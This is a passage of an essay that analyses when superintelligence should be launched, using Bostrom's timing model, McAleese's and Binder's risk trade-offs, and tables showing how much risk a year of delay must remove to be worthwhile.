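His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years instead of 40. If x is the risk that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

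(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. This striking number depends on the end of ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk would be wise, and his main question is when to launch. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. The risk starts at p₀ and falls steadily at a rate r as safety research advances, so that after t years it is P(t) = p₀ × exp(−rt). Life expectancy from launching at time t is

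E(t) = [1 − exp(−m₀t)] / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × [1 − P(t)] / m₁

The first term is the life that people can expect before the launch, and the second is what they can expect after it. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. Put another way, people should wait as long as another year would reduce the risk by more than m₀(1 − P) − m₁. This is the break-even risk reduction again, with a small allowance for the deaths that AI wouldn't prevent and for the chance that the launch fails anyway.

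Most of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates from this formula are short. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is eight months.

But Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, too high. He uses 1/40, or 2.5%, because people have 40 years left on average. That would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so an average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year. This shortcut doesn't affect the 97% result, which depends only on life expectancy, but it greatly overstates the harm from short delays. The next table shows the results of the same formula with the actual death rate of 0.75%.

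| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk | Best delay in the paper | Best delay with the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 5% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are slightly too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But in one of the models most favourable to speed, which excludes future people, waiting for years is still the best choice in many cases.

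Bostrom's more detailed models add reasons both to wait and to hurry. People may care less about distant years, which favours waiting if AI only lengthens life. Life after superintelligence may also be much better, which favours speed. He thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it, because they can then study the real thing. If the system already existed and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away, his advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it could be best to build the system as fast as possible and pause before deploying it.

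This argument supports only half of the e/acc position. It favors building AI quickly, but depends on developers being willing to stop when they have something valuable and their rivals are close behind.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has annoyed safety advocates. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic commenting on the paper expected people to cite its technically correct calculation as vague support for speed, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. His reply is fair, because most people care whether they live or die. They also care whether their grandchildren will exist, and most would object to strangers choosing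 a dangerous operation on their behalf. No single launch date suits everyone, because the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch and the young have the most to lose.

### Would faster AI protect us from other dangers?

Accelerationists can argue that extinction risk is also a reason for speed, because a friendly superintelligence could prevent wars, stop pandemics and deflect asteroids. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tests this argument by distinguishing state risks from step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. Step risks come all at once with a particular event, such as the arrival of a dangerous new technology.

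McAleese takes his figures from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each from natural pandemics and all other natural causes combined. Together these come to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times as much. On these figures, if there were no other dangers, hurrying AI to escape them would add far more risk than it removed.

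Other new technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (29/30) × (29/30) × (49/50) ≈ 8%

Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10%. If superintelligence came first and could protect us from the other dangers, humanity might face one major danger instead of several. McAleese's main objection is that hurrying leaves less time to make the superintelligence safe. The arithmetic supports him. If an 8% risk from the other dangers is spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 0.09 percentage points a year, so a one-year delay has to lower AI risk by only that much to compensate. If all of that risk fell within the next 20 years, the figure would be about 0.4 points, and the argument for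 speed would be much stronger.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) turns this trade-off into a rule. If only humanity's survival matters, we should launch AGI once the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success is no greater than the annual risk from other dangers. If that risk is 0.09% and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, we should launch when AI risk has fallen to about 0.8%. If research removes only 3% a year, we should launch at about 3%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and worried that selfish people would accept more. If research removes 10% a year, a selfish person with a 0.75% annual chance of dying would accept an AI risk of nearly 7%.

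Faster AI may also create the dangers it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to make new pathogens, and warn that AI assistants could multiply this number many times. An AI that can help an amateur make a virus will probably arrive before one that can protect everybody from it. An accelerationist could answer that speed shortens the dangerous period between the two. It might, but that helps only if the AI that arrives at the end of that period acts in humanity's interest.

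A similar argument concerns stagnation. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell think we may live in a "time of perils", in which humanity can already destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As Jones explains, they suggest that faster growth might get us through it sooner. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is 9.5% over 100 years but only 4.9% over 50. This is a good argument about state risks, which build up over time. But superintelligence is mainly a step risk, which comes from the transition itself, and making the transition sooner doesn't reduce that risk.

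The fear of stagnation carries more weight if a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire. It could also push research into secret military projects, or let computing power build up until AI advances suddenly. If AI would give everyone 1,400 years of life, a permanent ban would be almost as bad for people alive today as extinction. A 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent would then be as bad as raising the risk of extinction by nearly one percentage point, and worse than the year's delay itself. If AI would only prevent a quarter of deaths and add 10 years of life for each death prevented, the same chance would be equivalent to about 0.06 percentage points. People who expect the most from AI therefore have the strongest reason to want any pause to expire automatically.

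### How much risk does a year remove?

The comparison depends most on how much each year of delay would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. McAleese's estimate of one percentage point a year comes from guesses that AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year and doesn't say which is right. Jones assumes a value for how well safety spending works. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly, and the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take much longer.

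Experiments provide only indirect evidence. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten faults in small models, which showed that research can reduce some faults quickly. But no one knows how to estimate the effect on extinction risk from a reduction in flattery or deception in a small model.

We can at least work out what a delay would have to achieve. The next table uses the two median forecasts from the 2022 tournament and two higher figures.

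| Extinction risk without delay | Share a one-year delay must remove if AI would prevent every death | Share if AI would prevent a quarter of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | More than all of it | 49% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 25% | 6% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' risk estimate, expects AI to end death, and counts only people alive today should oppose a one-year delay even if it would eliminate the risk. If the risk is 10% or more, the delay needs to reduce it only slightly to be worthwhile. The forecasts are too uncertain to establish the actual risk, but they do show that people can disagree about a pause without either side being callous or hysterical.

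How much risk a year of delay removes also depends on when it comes and how developers use it. If they spend it waiting for permission to continue, it may remove none. It may also achieve little if it comes before the models that researchers most need to study exist, which favours delays like Amodei's that begin after a company has built a model. Delay may also make it more likely that a more careless rival builds advanced AI first, and we have to subtract that added risk from any benefit.

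The last table starts from a case in which speed is narrowly the better choice. The extinction risk is 3%, a year of delay would remove a tenth of it, and advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths. The delay then lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, but the deaths AI would have prevented in that year are equivalent to about 0.37 points. Changing any one input by the amount shown, with the others held fixed, makes delay the better choice. If the delay creates any extra danger, each of these changes has to be larger. For example, if it added 0.09 points of risk from other technologies, the year would have to remove 15.5% of the 3% risk instead of 12.5%.

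| Input | Value when speed wins | Delay wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that a year removes | 10% | Above 12.5% |
| Extinction risk without delay | 3% | Above 3.7% |
| Share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent | 50% | Below 40% |
| Share of those deaths that existing AI could prevent anyway | None | Above 20% |
| Years gained by each person saved, if extinction costs 40 years each | 40 | Below 32 |
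| Future people counted as victims of extinction | None | Above 2.1 billion, or about 16 years of births |
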